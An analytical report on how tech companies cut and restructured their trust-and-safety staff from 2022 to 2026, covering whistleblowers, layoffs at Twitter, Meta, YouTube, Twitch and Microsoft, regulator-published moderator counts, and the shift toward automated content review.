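The evidence that researchers lost freedom is stronger. Sattizahn and his colleagues are in a legal fight with their former employer, but Williams reached a similar conclusion after considering the documents. Earlier, in the summer of 2022, an anonymous former Meta researcher, apparently from outside that group, told Blackwell about "getting pushback from Legal" on research and projects that could have a large impact. The researcher didn't say which company's lawyers were responsible.

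The leak may not have been the only cause. By late 2021 state investigators were interested in Meta's records, which would give any company a reason to avoid writing down damaging findings. Its lawyers would probably have advised caution even if no employee had leaked anything. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief*, which supports Meta, cites a guide for corporate lawyers called *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*. A witness told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2026) in May that the public finally began to get the truth from companies' own records through lawsuits. If so, lawsuits give companies much the same reason to avoid candid research as leaks do, although Haugen's leak helped bring about some of those lawsuits.

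It also isn't clear how much users lost. Before the leak, executives could ignore candid research, as Zuckerberg did when he kept the boost for widely reshared posts. But staff sometimes won arguments with research, as they did over the angry reaction. Sattizahn says distorted or missing data often left his colleagues without the evidence they needed to push for safer products.

He wants outsiders to do the research, and thinks Meta will allow this only if a law requires it. Senator Chris Coons has proposed such a law, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act. Meta does have a voluntary research program on Instagram and well-being with the nonprofit Center for Open Science, but Sattizahn points out that Meta announced it two days before Zuckerberg testified to the Senate in January 2024. Researchers in the program can't see the posts and messages that users saw, and Meta can refuse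 their requests for data.

### Two dismissals in 2026

By 2025 Meta's leaders were openly discouraging leaks. In February The Verge obtained a recording of Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, telling employees that people expect a leak to pressure the company to change, but that "the opposite is more likely." The next month Gazetteer reported on a Meta job listing for a new team to carry out "complex internal investigations" of insiders.

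DeFriez and Sevedge were still working at Meta when they gave their evidence to Congress under pseudonyms in May 2025. Their lawyers described what happened next in a letter to the Senate, which Grassley (2026) attached to his own letter to Meta. In September DeFriez shared a Washington Post story about the disclosure on an internal message board, and the human resources department deleted his post. His manager told him that the department had been monitoring him for seven months. In January Meta told him it was eliminating his job in a reorganization. It dismissed Sevedge in May, on a day when he was due to travel for a research project. The lawyers say that each man had excellent reviews and, as far as he knew, was the only person on his team to lose his job.

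This is one side's account, and Meta was cutting other jobs in 2026. The lawyers also can't prove that Meta knew who the two men were, but they make a decent case that it could have worked this out. The Post had quoted from a message sent to DeFriez, and Meta could trace who had opened a file. Meta's lawyers had also tried to get Sattizahn to confirm the names, including during his cross-examination at the New Mexico trial. Senator Grassley asked Meta to respond by 5 August, but he said it still hadn't fully answered his April 2025 letter about Wynn-Williams.

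Whistleblowers who have already left a company have less to lose, and courts may want their evidence years later. Béjar was a key witness for the states that took Meta to trial in Oakland in August 2026, almost three years after his Senate hearing. *Instagram took ‘don’t ask, don’t tell’ approach to kids, former engineer testifies* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he told jurors the company had a "don't ask, don't tell" approach to children under 13. He also blamed a culture Zuckerberg had created, in which it was "practically impossible" to launch safety features, according to Michigan Public's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026).

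### Professional organizations

Most people who leave a safety team don't become whistleblowers. The Trust and Safety Professional Association (TSPA), founded in 2020, offers them training, a job board and contact with peers elsewhere. Its launch backers included Facebook and Google. It says it doesn't lobby. A related charity, the Trust and Safety Foundation, supports research and public education. TSPA held its first TrustCon, the field's main conference, in September 2022, a month before Musk bought Twitter. After the layoffs, it kept running the conference and helped people look for new jobs.

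TSPA estimates that more than 100,000 people work in the field worldwide, according to Blackwell. The estimate covers policy, operations and compliance staff, as well as safety specialists in product, research and engineering. Facebook alone claimed 40,000 in 2021, including contractors, so the total depends heavily on whether TSPA counts outsourced reviewers.

Two former Facebook integrity workers, Jeff Allen and Sahar Massachi, launched the Integrity Institute in October 2021, while newspapers were still publishing stories based on Haugen's documents. In a 2019 internal report, Allen had found that foreign troll farms were reaching 140 million Americans a month on Facebook. The institute's members join as individuals, and it has relied mainly on philanthropic money. It briefs legislators and regulators, which brings it closer to politics than TSPA, though it presents this as technical advice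 rather than lobbying. In 2023, after the first large layoffs, it published guides on protecting elections that even a company with few specialists could use.

Stanford's Internet Observatory started the Journal of Online Trust and Safety in 2021 with university and philanthropic support. The journal publishes peer-reviewed research and doesn't lobby. It continued after Stanford wound down most of the Observatory in 2024. It can preserve some of what researchers know, but employees still need their company's permission to publish what they learn at work.

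These organizations help specialists stay in the field after a layoff, so that another company can hire them. None of them is a union, and none is known to have persuaded a company to reverse its cuts. TSPA would have been poorly placed to try, since it depends partly on funding from the companies that were making the cuts.

### Blackwell's workshops

In June and July 2022, Blackwell held six online workshops, each with four to seven people, to find out what practitioners thought was wrong. Her 33 participants had a combined 230 years of experience at companies including Meta, Google and Twitter, and at universities and nonprofits. Seventeen stayed anonymous in the published study, and 11 of those were working full time for large technology companies.

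In each workshop, participants first listed obstacles to good moderation individually, then grouped them and voted on the most important. Pairs drew a map of how moderation currently works and redrew it as if money and technology imposed no limits. Finally, the group sorted its ideas by whether companies could achieve them in one, five or ten years. Blackwell coded the transcripts by theme, with help from a research assistant.

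Participants agreed that good moderation should follow clear principles consistently, take context into account, and prevent harm instead of only reacting to it. They also wanted companies to explain their decisions and let users challenge them. They complained that company incentives worked against these goals. A former Facebook product manager said that anything the company introduced to reduce harm also reduced engagement, and that performance reviews rewarded new features over essential work such as dealing with outsourcing firms. A data scientist said companies were also biased toward doing too little, because a bad decision to remove a post causes complaints immediately, while the damage from not moderating builds up slowly and is harder to measure.

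Sarah Roberts, an academic who had worked at Twitter, said that beyond a few areas covered by law, companies moderate well mainly because they fear bad publicity or losing users. A Washington Post journalist recalled that in 2017 Facebook wouldn't acknowledge having moderators until the congressional hearings. Participants wanted more regulation but doubted that legislators understood the work.

More spending on safety might not have satisfied them. Matthew Katsaros, a former Facebook researcher, wasn't sure the company's heavy spending on it had made things better. Another former employee said many people on some of Facebook's safety teams left within a year, so the company kept losing what they had learned.

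The workshops don't show how common these views are. Blackwell approached industry participants she already knew, which helped them speak freely but may have brought in people who agreed with her. She has worked for both Meta and Twitter. Most participants were white, Western and highly educated, and she acknowledges that the workers with the least job security are missing. The study came out in 2025, but she held the workshops before the mass layoffs, so the complaints about underinvestment date from when these teams were near their largest.

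Blackwell concludes that salaried safety staff and outsourced reviewers should organize together. This is more her own argument than her participants' proposal. They complained of isolation, but the one who suggested an "eyeball strike" to cut off Facebook's revenue wanted to unionize the company's users rather than its safety workers.

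## What was cut in 2022 and 2023, and how did the companies explain it?

In September 2022, Meta disbanded a small team that looked for possible harms in new products. Over the following winter and spring, Meta, Twitter, Google, Twitch and Microsoft all announced large layoffs that included some safety staff. The companies gave mostly financial reasons and said little about which safety jobs they had cut, so much of the detail comes from employees who spoke to reporters anonymously.

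### Twitter

On 4 November 2022, eight days after Musk bought Twitter, the company laid off about half its employees. That was roughly 3,700 people, according to The Express Tribune's *Twitter further cuts staff overseeing global content moderation*. *Twitter exec says 50% employees lost jobs following acquisition* (Dang, 2022) reported that Yoel Roth, the head of safety and integrity, tweeted that trust and safety had lost only about 15 percent of its staff. He added that the moderators who review posts were the least affected.

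This figure is more reliable than most because Roth ran the team and gave the number publicly. But he was also trying to calm users and advertisers four days before the US midterm elections. Musk offered similar reassurance that day without giving a number, tweeting that "Twitter's strong commitment to content moderation remains absolutely unchanged" (Michigan Public, *Twitter layoffs begin, sparking a lawsuit and backlash*, 2022).

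Some small teams fared much worse than average. Shannon Raj Singh, Twitter's human rights counsel, said the company had cut her entire team. Twitter also broke up a group that studied bias in its algorithms. Roth may not have counted either team as trust and safety, so his 15 percent figure could be accurate and still leave out people whose work protected users.

Roth resigned on 10 November. Two days later Twitter began cutting its contractors, some of whom found out when they could no longer log in. Platformer, citing unnamed sources, reported that about 4,400 of the 5,500 contractors had lost their jobs. Melissa Ingle, a data scientist among the contractors cut, told the Associated Press that she expected abuse on the service to increase. Hundreds of employees also resigned that month, after Musk told them to commit to "hardcore" work or leave.

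On 12 December 2022 Twitter dissolved its Trust and Safety Council, a group of about a hundred outside organizations and experts that had advised the company since 2016. Three members had resigned publicly a few days earlier, saying that users' safety was declining. Twitter emailed the rest shortly before it was due to meet with them, explaining that the council wasn't the best structure for getting outside advice. The members were unpaid, so Twitter can't have saved much money by dissolving the council.

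Twitter made more cuts in its Dublin and Singapore offices on 6 January 2023. *Twitter cuts workers addressing hate speech and trust and safety* (Wagner, 2023) cited unnamed sources who said that at least a dozen people had lost their jobs, including the head of site integrity for the Asia-Pacific region and the senior director of revenue policy. The sources said Twitter had also cut workers on teams handling misinformation policy, appeals and state media. Ella Irwin, Roth's successor, confirmed that there had been cuts but disputed part of this account. She said Twitter had merged some teams, dropped some roles that had too little work to justify them, and added staff to appeals.

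Irwin also told Reuters that Twitter had "thousands of people" in trust and safety who moderated content, and that it hadn't cut the teams that did this every day. By then, about 5,000 of Twitter's 7,500 employees had left or been fired under Musk, so most of those thousands must have been contractors. That seems to conflict with Platformer's report, which would leave only about 1,100 contractors of any kind, though Platformer's sources may not have counted moderators who worked for outsourcing firms. Figures that X later gave Australia's online safety regulator partly support Irwin's account, showing a 30 percent fall in trust-and-safety staff, including contractors, by May 2023.

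#### Musk's reasons

Musk said he had no choice but to cut staff because Twitter was losing $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year. The annual interest on the nearly $13 billion he had borrowed to buy the company was roughly the same amount. Twitter had lost money before he arrived, and advertisers were leaving, but much of the loss came from that debt.

Musk also disagreed with the trust-and-safety work itself. In November Twitter stopped enforcing its policy against misleading claims about Covid-19, so it needed fewer people for enforcement. Musk boasted that he wanted to reverse censorious decisions by the previous owners, according to a New York Times story as it appeared in Deccan Herald. The story overstates the cuts by listing the trust-and-safety team among those Musk eliminated, since the company still had a large one.

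Musk stated this motive most clearly in September 2023, when The Information reported that X had cut about half of its election integrity team. He wrote that the team had been undermining election integrity and added, "Yeah, they're gone." He didn't mention money. Less than a month earlier, the company had said it was expanding its safety and elections teams.

The third reason Irwin gave for needing fewer people was automation. She told Reuters in December 2022 that Twitter was relying on it more and dropping some manual reviews. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told KQED that this approach doesn't work because moderation requires "humans making nuanced decisions". She thought Twitter should have doubled its safety teams.

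Twitter had problems before the layoffs. Use of a racist slur surged as soon as Musk took over, when the trust-and-safety team was still nearly whole. The surge was very visible, but Finkelstein, a researcher whose institute tracks online hate, told KQED that Twitter's staff hadn't noticed it until the basketball player LeBron James posted about it.

### Meta

In September 2022, Meta broke up its Responsible Innovation team, which had around two dozen people, including engineers and ethics specialists. Margaret Stewart, a vice president, had set it up in 2018 to help product teams spot potential harms to society in advance. Its former director, Zvika Krieger, later warned about automated risk reviews. According to Fortune (2022), which linked the decision to Meta's efforts to control costs, Meta said most members would move to other roles but didn't guarantee everyone a job.

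The first company-wide round came on 9 November 2022, when Meta cut more than 11,000 jobs, about 13 percent of its workforce. In *Mark Zuckerberg’s Message to Meta Employees*, Zuckerberg (2022) said he had hired too many people because he expected the pandemic's boom in online shopping to last. Online shopping had instead returned to its earlier trend, while a weak economy, stronger competition and "ads signal loss" had hurt revenue. "Ads signal loss" refers mainly to Apple's decision to let iPhone users stop apps from tracking them, which made Facebook's ads harder to target.

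Zuckerberg wrote that every organization would lose people, that recruiting would be hit disproportionately, and that the business teams would be restructured more substantially. He didn't mention safety or integrity staff.

In March 2023 Zuckerberg announced another 10,000 job cuts, roughly 12 percent of the workforce, according to WHYY's *Facebook parent Meta slashes 10,000 jobs in its ‘Year of Efficiency’*. Meta made the cuts in stages. One in April reportedly affected 4,000 people and led some employees to complain about his leadership on internal message boards (Prakash (2023)). Together, the two rounds removed about a quarter of the jobs Meta had before the first one.

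By then he still pointed to the economy, but he also said he wanted a higher proportion of engineers. *‘It’s an especially bad time’* (Duffy, 2023) quotes him as writing that Meta had hired "many leading experts in areas outside engineering". He said these experts helped build better products, but he wanted Meta to remain mainly a company of technologists. This was bad news for the policy specialists and researchers among its safety staff, even if he wasn't thinking of them. He also promised that Meta would continue to meet its "critical and legal obligations", which gave no assurance to people doing voluntary safety work.

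#### How many safety jobs did Meta cut?

Meta wouldn't tell KQED what it had cut from its safety teams. A spokesperson said that integrity work remained a top priority and that the company still had over 40,000 people working on safety and security. Facebook had given the same total in September 2021, and Meta gave it again in late 2023, after both rounds of layoffs. The total includes contractors, so it could have stayed about the same even if Meta had replaced experienced employees with outsourced reviewers. It is also rounded, so it might not show the loss of several hundred people.

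According to CNBC, documents filed with the US Department of Labor showed that Meta had cut more than 100 jobs related to trust, integrity and responsibility, and at least 16 people from Instagram's well-being group. These numbers are probably too low, because an engineer who built software to detect fake accounts might have had the same job title as one who worked on ads.

CNBC also reported, citing three unnamed people, that the layoffs ended a fact-checking project that engineers had worked on for about six months. The tool would have let news agencies and other experts add comments to questionable articles on Facebook. Cancelling a nearly finished tool to improve efficiency suggests that Meta didn't value it much.

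Katie Paul, who runs the Tech Transparency Project, a research group critical of the big platforms, told Duffy she suspected Meta was being vague because it was cutting safety teams. But Meta was vague about most teams, so its vagueness isn't much evidence either way.

### Google

Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced on 20 January 2023 that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, more than 6 percent of its workforce. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told employees in *A difficult decision to set us up for the future* that the company had "hired for a different economic reality than the one we face today". He said a rigorous review had matched jobs to the company's highest priorities, and that the cuts reached across products, functions and regions. Three days later he defended the cuts to staff, saying that the problem would otherwise have become "much worse" (Coniam and Love, 2023, *Google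 CEO stands by his decision to lay off 12,000 workers*).

Alphabet made a profit of about $60 billion in 2022, so it could have afforded to delay the job cuts. But *Google parent Alphabet is slashing 12,000 jobs* (Love, Alba and Bergen, 2023) reported that investors had been pressing the company to curb its spending. Shareholders are also a source of outside pressure, and in this case they wanted a smaller payroll.

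The memo didn't mention YouTube's policy staff. According to people who spoke anonymously to the New York Times, YouTube fired two of its five misinformation specialists, including the manager, and two of the five policy leads who worked on hate speech and harassment. Versions of the story differ on who was left. An excerpt from the Times' *Combating Disinformation Wanes at Social Media Giants* quotes a source saying that only one person was in charge of misinformation policy worldwide. The Deccan Herald's version says that one person remained for political misinformation and two for medical misinformation. This is more likely to be right because it accounts for all three remaining specialists.

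YouTube therefore lost four of these ten specialists, while Alphabet as a whole lost about one employee in sixteen. If Alphabet had picked people at random, the chance of losing four or more of the ten would have been well under 1 percent. Companies don't pick people at random, and reporters look for the teams that lost the most. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that YouTube's managers saw these jobs as less important than most.

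These four people were a tiny share of the 10,000 that YouTube had promised in December 2017, but they helped write the rules that the reviewers enforced. If a new kind of election rumor appeared, one person would now have to decide how thousands of moderators should handle it.

Alphabet also cut at least a third of the staff at Jigsaw, according to press reports. Jigsaw develops tools against disinformation and online abuse, including software that news sites can use to screen readers' comments. Most of this work is separate from YouTube's moderation, so the cuts may have affected other websites more than YouTube.

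### Twitch and Microsoft

Twitch, Amazon's livestreaming service, laid off about 400 people in March 2023. It said growth in users and revenue hadn't met its expectations. Former employees told Duffy that the cuts included people working on responsible AI and other kinds of safety, but they didn't say how many. They wouldn't give their names because they feared losing their severance pay.

One former employee thought Twitch had felt comfortable cutting safety staff because it had recently paid for more outsourced reviewers, but didn't think those reviewers could replace the staff. Twitch's safety staff had started to rewrite unclear rules and plan ahead instead of only reacting to complaints, and outsourced reviewers have little say in what the rules should be. Twitch pointed Duffy to its layoff announcement, in which it said it took its responsibility to users "incredibly seriously".

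Microsoft announced 10,000 job cuts in January 2023, a little under 5 percent of its workforce. The cuts included the last members of its ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. Microsoft said the team had fewer than ten people and that hundreds of others still worked on responsible AI, according to Information Age's *AI ethics staff layoffs across big tech bring safety concerns*. Platformer reported that the team had once had about 30 members, most of whom Microsoft had transferred elsewhere in October 2022. In a recording of a meeting about the transfers, an executive said the company's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. Microsoft's point about staff numbers is reasonable, but the recording suggests that speed mattered as well as cost.

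### Did the companies single out safety?

The available figures look like this:

| Company and date | Cut across the company | Known safety cuts | Where the safety figure comes from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twitter, November 2022 | About 50% | About 15% of trust and safety | Roth, on the record |
| Twitter, January 2023 | Unknown | At least a dozen people | Unnamed sources; Irwin confirmed cuts but gave no number |
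| Meta, November 2022 to May 2023 | About 25% | More than 100 jobs | Government filings found by CNBC |
| YouTube, January 2023 | Just over 6% of Alphabet | Four of ten policy specialists | Unnamed sources |
| Jigsaw, early 2023 | Just over 6% of Alphabet | At least a third | Press reports |
| Twitch, March 2023 | About 400 people | Unknown | Unnamed former staff; public posts |
| Microsoft, early 2023 | Just under 5% | One team of fewer than ten | Microsoft |

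Only Twitter gave comparable percentages for its safety staff and the whole company. Its safety cuts were the most famous of the period, but they were proportionally much smaller than its cuts to other work. This was still true in spring 2023. Twitter had lost about 30 percent of its trust-and-safety workforce by May, while Musk told the BBC in April that total staff had fallen from just under 8,000 to about 1,500, or roughly 80 percent. Musk may have realized that he couldn't run Twitter without moderators.

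The cuts to small specialist teams look more selective. Twitter lost its human rights team, Meta its Responsible Innovation team, and YouTube two of its five misinformation specialists. These people mostly wrote rules or warned colleagues about future problems. If a company fires half its reviewers, it has a backlog of complaints within days, but it may take a year or more to notice that nobody is asking what a new product could do to teenagers. A manager who has to save money quickly will therefore find it easier to cut the specialists.

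This pattern may partly reflect how the cuts became public. The loss of a small team makes a good story, and its former members tend to know reporters. Contract reviewers let go by an outsourcing firm are less likely to attract attention, and they don't appear in the client's layoff totals. The hundred or so jobs Meta cut also can't be expressed as a percentage of its own safety employees, because Meta has never said how many of its 40,000 safety staff it employed directly.

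Paul told Duffy that Twitter had "provided cover" for other companies by cutting first. Twitter's cuts may have made later ones less embarrassing, but Meta had broken up its Responsible Innovation team seven weeks before Musk took over. Katie Harbath, the former Facebook policy director, thought instead that executives had spent years paying for safety work, were still getting criticized, and had begun to ask, "is this worth the investment?" She was guessing at their thinking, although she had worked with some of them for years.

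### Did any of the teams come back?

X later hired some moderators. In January 2024, days before a Senate hearing on child sexual exploitation, it announced plans for a center in Austin, Texas, with 100 full-time moderators who would focus mainly on that problem. There is no sign that it restored the human rights team or the advisory council. Twitch ended its contracts with all the members of its own Safety Advisory Council in 2024.

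Microsoft didn't bring back the ethics and society team, but it said in 2024 that the number of people working on responsible AI had grown from 350 to over 400 in the previous year. Google hasn't announced any replacements for the YouTube specialists. It didn't announce the cuts either, so it could have filled the jobs without saying so.

Meta didn't bring back its Responsible Innovation team, and in November 2023 it split up its Responsible AI team, moving most of its members to generative AI products. Money was no longer the problem by then, since Meta's revenue rose 16 percent in 2023. Zuckerberg had already told employees in May that he didn't intend to restore the company to what it was before the layoffs. "I wanted to get to a scrappier place," he said, according to Fortune (2023).

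## How can safety capacity be measured when contractors and software do most of the reviewing?

In the seven months after Musk bought Twitter, the company cut 80 percent of its safety engineers but only 12 percent of its contract moderators. X gave these figures to Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, who had sent it a legal notice in June 2023. According to eSafety's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*, X had estimated its staff cuts before but never given specific figures on where they fell.

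### The eSafety table

These are the main global figures in eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024):

| Staff | 27 October 2022 | 31 May 2023 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All trust-and-safety staff, including contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Safety engineers | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Moderators employed by Twitter | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Contract moderators | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |
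| Public policy staff | 68 | 15 | −78% |
| Staff who worked only on hateful conduct | 0 | 0 | None |

Which row matters depends on the question. Someone who reported a slur in May 2023 needed a moderator, and Twitter still had 2,356 moderators, 13 percent fewer than before. If spammers found a new trick, Twitter needed engineers to update its software, but most of its engineers were gone. A charity in Sydney that wanted to discuss abuse of Aboriginal users had no local contact, because Twitter had cut all three of its Australian policy staff.

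Percentages can also mislead when the groups differ so much in size. The 52 percent cut to employed moderators removed 56 people, while the 12 percent cut to contractors removed 308.

It isn't clear whether the rows overlap. If the 4,062 includes the moderators, the number of other trust-and-safety staff fell from 1,342 to 493, or by 63 percent. But X reported only 111 trust-and-safety staff in the Asia-Pacific region, including contractors, and 2,053 moderators there, so it must have left most of those moderators out of the regional total. If the worldwide total excludes moderators, the combined workforce was 6,782 and fell by 23 percent.

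The bottom row shows zero because X never had specialists in hateful conduct, so it had none to cut. X explained that a broader team worked on hateful conduct along with other kinds of toxicity.

eSafety found that some of X's original answers were incorrect, irrelevant or significantly incomplete, and that X had failed to comply with the notice. X supplied more information after the deadline. The table is still much more useful than a single total, but it relies on X's own counting.

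### What is in Meta's 40,000?

Meta has given the public far less detail about its 40,000 safety and security staff. Reviewers are the best-documented part of that total, and they numbered roughly 15,000 in both December 2018 and January 2022. *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (Barrett, 2020) found that outside vendors employed the overwhelming majority of them.

Most of the growth from 30,000 to 40,000 must therefore have come from the 25,000 or so people other than the reviewers, who presumably include engineers, policy writers and investigators. Meta also has employees who review posts as part of a broader job, and a headcount can't show how much time they spend reviewing.

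Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), published that August, still gave the total as "around 40,000". Facebook had first announced that figure almost four years earlier, and there had been two rounds of mass layoffs since.

Meta's figure of 40,000 could still have been accurate, because it is rounded and includes contractors. Rounding to the nearest 5,000, for example, could hide a fall from 42,000 to 38,000. Meta could also have moved people into the category from elsewhere, or kept using an old figure that sounded reassuring. Outsiders can't tell which happened, so the figure is almost useless as evidence about the layoffs.

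### Moderators by language in the EU

The DSA requires more detail. DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) explains that very large platforms must report on the people they dedicate to moderation in the EU, broken down by official language, and on their qualifications and training. They publish these reports at least every six months. The language breakdown doesn't show who employs the moderators or where they work.

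The table below compares counts from different dates. INACH's *Overview of the latest transparency reports under the DSA*, a brief from a network that campaigns against online hate, lists the number of moderators for each language at Meta and YouTube in early 2025. The early 2025 totals for both companies, and the total for Meta's August 2025 report, are sums of the counts for each language. The 2026 figures come from the newsletter Shopifreaks (2026) and Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026).

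| Company | Earlier count | Later count | Change | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 2,294 (October 2023) | 1,849 (spring 2024) | −19% | Moderators who also work on other regions |
| Meta | 7,752 (February 2025) | 7,932 (August 2025) | +2% | Facebook and Instagram reviewers assigned to an EU language |
| Meta | About 7,700 (March 2026) | About 5,900 (August 2026) | −23% | EU moderators |
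| TikTok | 6,354 (October 2024) | 3,738 (first half of 2026) | −41% | EU moderators |
| YouTube | About 10,000 (2020) | 12,084 (February 2025) | Not comparable | The 2020 figure is Barrett's and includes other Google products |

Comparisons between companies are risky because each one decided for itself whom to count. Social Media Today's *Does X now have a lot fewer moderators than other apps* points out that X's 1,849 moderators don't work only on the EU. X's first European count, 2,294, was close to the 2,356 moderators it had worldwide in May 2023, according to the Australian table. X seems to have reported its global team both times.

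If the two sets of figures are comparable, X lost 364 moderators in the seven months after the takeover and about 500 more by spring 2024. The later cut was larger but got much less attention than the layoffs of November 2022.

The Daily Dot reported that fewer than 10 percent of X's moderators in the first report mainly spoke a language other than English, including two who spoke Italian. By the second report, X had dropped its Bulgarian, Croatian, Latvian and Polish moderators, which left seven EU languages, according to Euronews (2024). A company representative said X had hired more people for its "threat disruption team" and that automated tools were more effective than human resources. The European Commission asked X for internal documents about the reduction (*Commission requests information from X on decreasing content moderation resources*, 2024).

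Meta's total of 7,932 reviewers is large by comparison, but two-thirds of them worked in Spanish or Portuguese, and many of those also handled posts from Latin America. Meta had three reviewers for Latvian, about one for every 370,000 of Latvia's 1.1 million Facebook users, and three people can't cover every hour of the week. It has about 4,600 other reviewers for material, such as nudity, that can be judged without knowing a particular language. YouTube puts 5,747 of its moderators in a similar category, and two-thirds of the rest work in English.

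*Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* corrects for some of this by comparing moderator counts at six platforms with estimates of how much people post in each language. It finds that Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic get far fewer moderators per post than English. Comparing Meta's 3,045 Spanish reviewers with its 310 for English therefore makes its Spanish moderation look better staffed than it is.

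The trend also depends on which dates are compared. TikTok's count was 41 percent lower than in October 2024, but it had risen by 64 moderators in the latest six months. The reports have followed a common template only since February 2026, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, so a change between 2024 and 2026 may partly reflect a change in counting. That probably doesn't explain a fall as large as TikTok's, and the company announced closures of moderation teams in several countries during the same period.

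### Barcelona and Dublin

On 3 April 2025 the outsourcing firm Telus dismissed about 2,000 Facebook moderators in Barcelona, none of whom counted toward Meta's layoff totals. infoLibre's *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* reports that the dismissals took only hours. Half the staff covered Spain and Latin America, and the rest covered French, Portuguese, Italian, Dutch and Scandinavian markets.

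Between Meta's February and August 2025 reports, the number of reviewers for Spanish, French, Portuguese, Italian, Dutch, Danish and Swedish fell by only 181, from 6,526 to 6,345. The drop was most likely small because the work moved to other offices. infoLibre reports that Telus greatly expanded its offices in Sofia and Guatemala right after it closed the one in Barcelona. Meta doesn't give the date of its count, so it may also have counted some of the Barcelona staff before they left.

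In its report, Meta counts a new reviewer in Sofia the same as one in Barcelona who had done the job for six years. Replacing the experienced reviewer with the new one saves money and leaves the total unchanged, but the new reviewer has to learn rules that run to hundreds of pages. Some of the smaller languages did lose reviewers, with Danish falling from 39 to 23 and Italian from 427 to 343.

In Dublin, Covalen, Meta's main moderation contractor, announced in spring 2026 that it would dismiss 720 people. About 400 of them had worked there for less than two years and so didn't qualify for severance pay. Many moderators in this position have to wait six months before they can work for another contractor with the same client. If they can't afford to wait, the industry will lose some of their experience.

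This time the published count of EU moderators fell, from about 7,700 in March to 5,900 in August. Covalen's cuts could explain at most 40 percent of that drop. Shopifreaks links the reduction to Meta's plan to give more of the work to AI.

Thomas Le Bonniec, a sociologist who studies people who work on AI, suspects that companies use automation as an excuse to move the work to places where staff are paid less and have less security. His explanation fits Barcelona, where Telus had also lost court cases over unequal pay and a moderator's psychological injury. It fits the 2026 figures less well, because the total fell too. Barrett noted in 2020 that outsourcing let platforms hire moderators quickly without worrying about laying them off later.

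### How much of the reviewing does software do?

Meta was already using AI for 50 percent of its content review in June 2026, when the Financial Times reported that the company was aiming for 90 percent (Hutchinson, 2026). Hutchinson's headline, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, overstates the plan, because having AI do 90 percent of the review doesn't mean cutting 90 percent of the staff. If the total amount of review stayed the same, the share done by people would fall from half to a tenth, an 80 percent reduction in their work. The number of jobs might fall by less, since the remaining cases would probably be harder and take longer.

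The percentage also depends on what Meta counts. In the first half of 2025, software made 81 percent of Facebook's removals of ordinary posts in the EU. Nearly half of those removals were of spam, which software handles almost entirely. Without spam, software's share drops to 66 percent. Software made only 15 percent of removals for bullying and 11 percent for violence and incitement. A company could therefore report a high rate of automation while people still made most of the difficult decisions. It could also hand those decisions to software and raise the rate only a little.

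Meta publishes one indicator of the software's accuracy, the share of automated removals that it later reverses. On Facebook this ranged from 5.9 percent in Slovenian to 24.7 percent in Maltese, with Italian at 23.1 percent. The software may be worse at Italian, or Italians may be more likely to appeal. The figure also excludes harmful posts that the software missed.

Telus introduced an AI assistant during the last months of its Barcelona office. Neil Seghier, a researcher who has followed the moderators there since 2018, said the most optimistic moderators thought the assistant was right half the time, while its harshest critics, usually the most experienced moderators, said it was always wrong. People whose jobs are at risk may judge the software harshly, but these moderators also checked its work.

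### Did moderation get worse?

Headcount measures what a company puts into safety, but it can stay steady while users get less moderation. The Danish Ministry of Higher Education and Science's *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* cites a study by Digitalt Ansvar, which found that Meta cut the amount of moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74 percent during 2025 after changing its policies. Yet Meta's count of EU reviewers stayed between about 7,700 and 7,900 from the start of 2025 to March 2026.

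The number of removals isn't a good measure of safety capacity. Facebook reported removing about 539,000 posts for hate speech in the EU in its February 2025 report and 923,000 in the next one, even though Meta had loosened its rules in between. People may have posted more hate speech, or Facebook may have found more of it.

#### Response times at X

In the Australian data, X's median time to answer reports of hateful conduct rose after the takeover from 10 to 12 hours for posts and from 16 to 28 hours for direct messages. eSafety said in its press release that users waited "up to 28 hours", but 28 hours is the median, so half of the reports about direct messages took at least that long. These delays mattered because X had no software to look for hate in direct messages. Over 16 months it identified only 18 hateful direct messages, all from user reports.

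The slowdown coincided with the staff cuts, but Twitter was also getting more reports. It received about 865,000 in the nine months before the takeover and 830,000 in the seven months after, or 23 percent more per day. The increase could account for much of the delay on posts even if no moderator had left. In both periods, Twitter found violations in fewer than 1 percent of the reports, so its moderators were about as likely to reject a complaint after the takeover as before.

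Speed is also a poor measure of quality. A company can answer every complaint in a second by rejecting it automatically. *Trading nuance for scale?* (2025), a study of the EU's database of moderation decisions, found a strong correlation between automation and speed. Meta's response times will probably improve as software takes over reviewing, whether or not its decisions improve.

#### Studies of hate speech

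Two studies summarized by eSafety found more hate on Twitter after Musk bought it. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism, searched for antisemitic tweets in English from June 2022 to February 2023 and found 325,739. The weekly average rose from 6,204 before the takeover to 12,762 after it. Researchers at the University of Southern California used machine learning to identify users who posted hate, and found that the average amount these users posted each day nearly doubled after the takeover.

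Both studies compare Twitter with itself at an earlier date, and eSafety reports no comparison with another service over the same months, so something in the news could have increased hate everywhere. The California study also selected people who posted hate, so it doesn't show what happened to a typical user's feed.

X objected that researchers should count how many people see hateful posts. It said that posts it labelled as hateful got 81 percent less reach than others, and that hate speech got fewer views per post than harmless uses of the same slurs. Views are a better measure of harm than the number of posts, but X compared different kinds of posts instead of comparing hateful posts from before and after the takeover. If the number of hateful posts doubles, each one has to get half as many views on average to keep total exposure the same, and X's figures don't show whether views per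 hateful post fell after the takeover.

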